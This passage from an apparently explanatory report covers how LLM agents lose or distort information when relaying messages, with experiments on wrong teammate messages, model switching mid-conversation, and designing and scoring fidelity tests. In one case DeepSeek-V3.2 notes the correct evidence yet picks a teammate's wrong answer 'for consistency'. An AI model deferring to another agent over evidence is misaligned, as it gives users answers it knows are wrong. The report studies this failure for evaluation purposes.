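| Wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| Correct | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |

The rewriting also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter version, the editing model changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. GPT-4o-mini then lost 12 of 48 correct answers on LBMusique and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, while Kimi-K2.6 lost 3 of 49 and 2 of 83. On BIRD, three receivers together lost 1 of 113. So a wrong conclusion alone can make a receiver lose correct answers, but apparently not for database queries.

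### Warnings and reasoning gave little protection

The team showed receivers the same wrong messages on HotpotQA in four ways: as a teammate's draft, as an unverified tool's output, with no source, and as a teammate's draft with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence. In each version, GPT-4o-mini gave up 16 to 18 of 64 correct answers. It gave up one with no message, so random variation can't explain the difference. Kimi-K2.6 gave up only 3 to 6 of 70.

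Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect the correct answer, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. In one HotpotQA case, the question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the US. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then answered Wang "for consistency". Two annotators examined 60 such reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Kimi and found that in nearly all of them, the model cited the relevant evidence before following the wrong message.

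These receivers had noticed the right facts, so a message that preserved more of the facts wouldn't have been enough. Pitre and colleagues' debating agents may have had the same problem, as they often abandoned a correct answer that one of them had given.

### Filtering out unreliable messages

Removing a wrong message recovers part of the loss, while removing a correct one causes a new loss. Let g be the average gain from removing a wrong message and c the average cost of removing a correct one. If a detector's precision q is the share of flagged messages that are really wrong, filtering helps when

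qg > (1 − q)c, so q > c / (g + c)

On BIRD, g was 10.9 points and c was 20.7, so at least 66 percent of the flagged messages had to be wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, g was 1.7 points and c was 25.4, so at least 94 percent had to be wrong.

Gong and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector and had GPT-4o-mini answer without the flagged messages.

| Benchmark | Detector's precision | Score with all messages | Score after filtering | Score after filtering, different receiver for flagged items |
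|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 91.8% | 40.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| LBMusique | 81.1% | 53.9 | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.0% | 74.2 | 73.0 | 76.9 |

Filtering alone gave a modest gain on BIRD, very little on LBMusique and a small loss on 2WikiMultihopQA, where most flagged messages were correct. The larger gains in the last column also come from a change of model. Across eight replacement receivers on BIRD, a receiver's accuracy without any message explained 77 percent of the variance in how much it recovered, so much of the benefit probably comes from using a more capable model.

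A message with a wrong answer may still be worth keeping for its reasoning. When Kimi-K2.6 sent wrong answers on LBMusique, its messages lowered scores by 22.8 points on the 18 items the receiver could solve alone and raised them by 19.1 points on the 69 it couldn't. In most cases where such a message helped, its reasoning contained the correct answer.

These figures are for receivers that had all the evidence needed to answer. When Gong and colleagues withheld the evidence, the message raised the average score in all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, by 11 to 76 points. In many relays, the receiver has only part of the evidence or none, so removing messages would usually lower its score more. The tasks had short answers that a program could check, so the rates may not apply to open-ended work.

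### When a different model takes over a conversation

A receiver can also be affected by text that contains all the facts but comes from another model. Providers sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example after an upgrade or when one service fails. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with a switch matrix. One model, A, wrote every reply except the last, and another, B, wrote the last one with the whole conversation in view. The switch effect is

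Δ(A→B) = average of [score(A→B) − score(B→B)]

where score(B→B) is B's result after it has written the whole conversation itself.

The experiment covered all 81 ordered pairs of nine models, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the models answer a series of questions about a passage that stays in the context. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions, such as a required keyword or a length limit, and a program checks whether the model has met them all. Of the 72 pairs with two different models, 16 had a significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

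| Benchmark | Earlier replies by | Last reply by | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 |
| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | +4.2 |
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.5 |

On Multi-IF, 16 of the 18 significant effects were improvements, and GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the last reply in 13 of those. Part of the improvement may not be due to the last model, because the score also depends on how well the first model followed the early instructions. On CoQA, 9 significant effects were positive and 7 negative. The passage was always available, so Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the last model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of checking them against the text. This would resemble what Gong and colleagues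 observed, but the experiment didn't test the explanation directly.

The effects followed a fairly simple pattern:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + error

Here μ is the average effect, α(A) is the influence of the model that wrote the earlier replies, and β(B) is how strongly the last model responds to another model's text. This formula explained 70 percent of the variance on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF. A model's influence on its successors correlated moderately between the two benchmarks (about 0.6), but its response to another model's text correlated only weakly (about 0.2). A developer therefore can't assume that a model that copes well with another model's text in one kind of conversation will do so in a different kind.

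*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) also found that the effect of changing models depends on the pair. An agent's compliance rate under pressure differed by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek. The 0.7-point difference was no more than the variation between repeated runs.

Khraishi and colleagues recommend that, before switching models in a working system, developers replay stored conversations through the new model and compare its replies with those it gives when it has written the whole conversation itself. They also recommend recording which model wrote each turn and checking the first replies after a switch, so that developers can trace a drop in quality to the change of model.

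## Designing a fidelity test and reading its results

Replaying stored conversations before a change of model, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend, tests one part of a system. A test of a whole relay has seven steps:

1. State what the receiver must be able to do. In the pump example, the scheduling agent has to choose between restarting the pump, waiting and ordering a part. Whether the message mentions 14 tests or 15 hardly affects that choice, but losing "until Ortiz approves" does.
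2. Fix the ground truth. Before any model writes a message, list the facts, conclusions and instructions that the receiver needs. Then have a program confirm that every listed fact appears in the source.
3. Choose the measures. Closed questions suit names and numbers, while certainty, scope and prohibitions need an implication test. The receiver's own decisions show whether a loss matters in practice.
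4. Run the controls. Test the receiver with no message, with the full source and with an ideal message.
5. Hold the grader fixed. Use the same grading model, instructions and matching rules for every relay and every hop.
6. Check the grader against people on a sample of messages.
7. Score every hop. The score of the last message can't show where in the chain the loss occurred.

The tester should also decide beforehand how to score edge cases. Zeng's program matched numbers only as a whole, so "170" did not count as "17". It passed invalid JSON to the next hop and graded it like any other message. If a tester discards invalid messages, the format that breaks most often will look better than it is.

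Several of these steps also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), general guidance on testing AI models from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance advises evaluators to define their purpose first, keep graders and scoring criteria the same, and check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. In a relay, that would be names and numbers, at the expense of certainty and permissions. The guidance is for capability tests with existing benchmarks, so applying it to relays goes beyond its intended use.

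### What the controls show

| Control | What the receiver gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Only the question | How often it is right by guessing or from general knowledge |
| Full source | Everything the writer had | How often the receiver or grader fails when nothing is missing |
| Ideal message | A message by someone who knows what the receiver needs, within the same length limit | Whether the limit leaves enough room |

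With these controls, the tester can calculate how much of the possible benefit a message delivered:

share delivered = (score with message − score without) / (score with ideal message − score without)

In Liu's games, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.96 marks out of 5 without information, 3.77 in a chain with notes and 4.96 with the designer's note. The chain's notes therefore added 1.81 of a possible 3.00 marks, or 60 percent. Using the raw score of 3.77 would have given 75 percent.

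The ideal message needs its own test. Several of Liu's designer's notes stated every rule, but the model checking them still failed until someone reworded the notes. The full source doesn't always produce the best answers either, since some models answer better from a good summary than from a long document.

Zeng's study had no full-source control, in which the grader answers the questions from the original briefs. With the strong model, key-value messages scored 97.3 percent from the first hop onwards, which looks like a loss of 2.7 points in the conversion, but the grader may have misread some key-value lines. Zeng therefore treats the losses at the first hop as upper limits.

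The measure also has to register partial success. In Liu's experiment, gpt-5.6-luna reached the goal in 7 percent of late lives when it worked in a chain and 15 percent when it worked as a single agent. Both rates are so low that a test of completion alone could easily have missed the loss, which was clear in the marks.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one relay keeps 97 percent of facts and another only 95 percent. Two conventional choices determine the sample size. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80 percent, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of independent facts needed for each relay is

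n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With 0.97 and 0.95, n is about 1,500.

Facts from the same message are not independent, however. A writer that cuts a message short loses several at once. If each message has m facts and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two facts in the same message, the tester has to multiply n by the design effect:

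1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 12 facts per message and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 3.2, so the test needs about 4,800 facts, or 400 messages, for each relay. By the same calculation, 50 messages per relay can reliably reveal a drop from 95 to 87 percent, but not a much smaller one.

Sending the same sources through both relays can reduce the number of sources needed. If a source that is difficult for one relay is usually difficult for the other, comparing their results source by source removes much of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two relays' scores, about 200 sources would be enough.

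The analysis has to use the same grouping. Liu averaged scores within each game before calculating confidence intervals, so thousands of lives in 56 games counted as 56 cases. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each item along with the effect of interest. NIST, the US standards institute, tested this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3. It found that mixed models can estimate accuracy correctly and quantify uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

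### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss a fact that is in the message, or accept one that isn't. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of present facts that it recognises, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of missing facts that it reports as missing. If the true recall is θ, the grader will on average report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for θ:

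θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A grader with a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 90 percent will score a relay that keeps 97 percent of the facts at 95.4 percent, and one that keeps 95 percent at 93.6 percent. The grader's mistakes make the better relay look about as bad as the worse one really is. They also shrink the gap from 2 points to 1.8 and raise the required sample from about 1,500 independent facts to 2,600.

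This grader overstates recall when the true recall is below 83 percent and understates it when the true recall is above that, so a weak relay will look somewhat better than it is and a strong one somewhat worse.

To estimate the grader's two error rates, people have to read a sample of messages and mark which facts each one contains. When recall is high, labels for present facts matter most, because nearly all the facts the grader judges are present. For the grader in the example, estimating recall to within 1 point would take about 900 of these labels, even with an unlimited number of test messages. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels for present facts and ten for absent ones, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

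Comparing two relays needs less precision. If the grader has the same error rates for both, the true difference is the measured one divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.88 here. But even a fixed grader may grade prose more accurately than JSON, or early messages more accurately than garbled late ones, and then it will produce a difference that isn't there. The sample for human checking should therefore include messages from every format and every hop.

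The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. That is reasonable for a name or a port number, but less so for certainty, where the people who rated rewritten sentences for Belem and colleagues agreed only weakly with one another. For such judgments, a tester should have several people label each message and should report how much the labelers disagree.

Agreement between two grading models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes. Liu's two graders had a kappa of 0.81, and the main grader was right in all ten disagreements that Liu examined. But examining only disagreements can't reveal mistakes the two graders share.

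RAND, a US research organisation, reports normalised mean absolute errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points for its automatic graders of open-ended answers. The best grader did at least as well as a small preliminary group of non-experts. Because these are typical errors on single scores, a grader shouldn't decide alone whether one important message is safe to use, though some of the errors would cancel out in an average. Closed questions with answers that a program can match should cause fewer errors.

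Methods for validating graders are still developing. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates a grader's biases at the same time as the effect under study. In the US, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to invite comments, until 31 March 2026, on draft guidance that NAAIMES's document builds on.

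### Does loss multiply at every hop?

People often estimate the loss in a long chain by multiplying. If one hop keeps a share q of the content, then n hops should keep

Rₙ = qⁿ

This assumes that every hop removes the same share of what remains, whatever the document and whatever happened before.

The editing experiments by Laban and colleagues can be used to test this rule. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip, so the rule predicts a score of about 56 after ten (0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). The measured score was 71.5. All 19 models in the study finished with higher scores than the rule predicts from their first trip.

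One reason may be that documents differ in difficulty. Suppose half the documents lose nothing on any trip and the other half keep 88.6 percent each time. The average after one trip is again 94.3 percent. But after ten trips, the easy half is still at 100 percent and the difficult half is at about 30, for an average of 65.

| Round trips | Same loss for all documents | Half easy, half difficult | Measured for GPT 5.4 |
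|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 71.5 |

The average falls more and more slowly because the difficult documents soon have little left to lose. In the measured scores, GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 percent in the first trip but less than 1 percent of what remained in the tenth. In the example, each document's rate of loss stays constant, so a slowing decline in the average does not by itself show that the model is becoming more careful.

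Mixed difficulty is one possible explanation. Later trips also often repeated earlier edits, which causes less damage than making new ones, and some damage reversed itself. A more uneven mixture could predict too little loss. If three-quarters of the documents lost nothing and the rest kept 77.2 percent per trip, the average after ten trips would be about 77 percent. Many mixtures fit the same average curve, so the tester needs the scores of individual documents to choose between them.

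Multiplying fails even more clearly when the first hop does different work from the later ones. In Zeng's experiment, the weak model kept 80 percent of the facts when it first converted prose into JSON. Six hops at that rate would leave 26 percent, but the measured figure was about 75, because copying existing JSON is much easier than creating it. A better formula separates the two kinds of work:

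Rₙ = e × rⁿ⁻¹

Here e is the share that survives the first conversion, and r is the share that survives each later hop. For the weak model's JSON, e is 0.80 and r is about 0.988. Estimating both requires scores from at least two hops, and a third is needed to check whether r stays constant.

### What different patterns of loss call for

An average fidelity of 97 percent can mean that every message lost 3 percent of its content or that one in ten lost 30 percent and the rest lost nothing. These problems have different remedies, so the tester should plot every chain separately before looking at the average.

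| Pattern | What the separate chains look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the first step | Most drop at the first hop, then stay level | Use a stronger model or clearer instructions for the first conversion, and check its result against the source |
| Rare large failures | Most stay level, and a few drop sharply at one hop | Check every message, and repeat a failed hop from the last good version |
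| Steady drift | Most fall a little at every hop | Use fewer hops, or return to the source for each new message |

The experiments already described show all three patterns. In Zeng's study, the strong model's key-value messages lost content at the first step, while the weak model's free prose drifted. Rare large failures caused most of the loss in the editing experiments by Laban and colleagues.

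Detecting rare failures also requires a larger test. If a large failure occurs in 1 percent of hops, a tester needs about 300 independent hops to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If n independent hops produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, after 30 hops without a failure, a failure rate of 10 percent is still plausible.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

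Average fact recall doesn't show how many messages are complete. Suppose two relays each keep 97 percent of facts, and each message has 12 facts. The first relay loses facts independently, so 31 percent of its messages lack at least one. The second loses every fact in some messages and none in the rest, so only 3 percent of its messages are incomplete, but those are empty. A receiver that can detect an empty message would be safer with the second relay.

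In the editing experiments, large failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points across all runs. Only 55 percent of runs had such failures, and those runs lost about 48 points to them on average. Few documents therefore probably ended near the average final score of 71.5. Someone who delegates a single ledger needs to know the chance of a large failure as well as the average score.

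A tester should report at least the average score, the 10th-percentile score, and the share of messages that lost something essential. The essential items come from the first step of the procedure, and for the pump report they would include the ban on restarting. A relay that kept 11 of 12 facts in every message would average 92 percent, but if the missing fact were always the ban, every message would be dangerous.

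### Why one study finds almost no loss and another about 25 percent

Zeng's strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts over six hops, while the three best models tested by Laban and colleagues lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits. Zeng attributes such differences to the task. Each hop in his relay had to reproduce the brief, whereas chains that collapse either transform their content or use a weak model. This is plausible because a model has to decide where each entry belongs when it splits a ledger by category, but not when it copies one.

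But the studies also differ in their models, number of steps, text lengths, distractors and scoring. A side experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which GPT 5.4 edited documents of different lengths without distractors, suggests that these differences matter a lot. The table compares results after six steps.

| Task | Length of the text | Model | Score after six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a brief | 12 facts | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 97.3–100 |
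| Transforming a document | About 1,000 tokens | GPT 5.4 | 96.1 |
| Transforming a document | About 10,000 tokens | GPT 5.4 | 83.0 |
| Transforming a document, with distractors | 2,000–5,000 tokens | GPT 5.4 | 85.4 |

With short documents and the same number of steps, transforming scored almost as high as copying, so the task alone seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, at least for a strong model. The comparison is rough because the first row shows fact recall and the others show weighted similarity. The experiment on length also used just five documents, each a list of entries that the researchers could shorten easily. Such lists may be easier to edit than the prose and music in the main benchmark.

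An experiment that could separate the causes would use one model, one set of sources and two tasks. In the copying task, the model would reproduce each document at every step. In the transforming task, it would alternate between an edit and its inverse. Each document would come in a short and a long version, making four conditions, all with the same number of steps and no tools or distractors.

| Result | Most likely cause of the loss |
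|---|---|
| Transforming loses content at both lengths, and copying at neither | The task |
| Both tasks lose content in long documents, and neither does in short ones | Length |
| Only transforming long documents loses content | The combination of task and length |

To find out how much of the gap between the published results comes from scoring, the tester would grade every reconstructed document twice, once with closed questions about its facts and once with a parser that compares it with the original. If the two methods disagree about the same documents, the scoring accounts for part of the gap. The closed questions could also grade each edited document before the edit is reversed, which would show whether the model lost content during the edit or its reversal.
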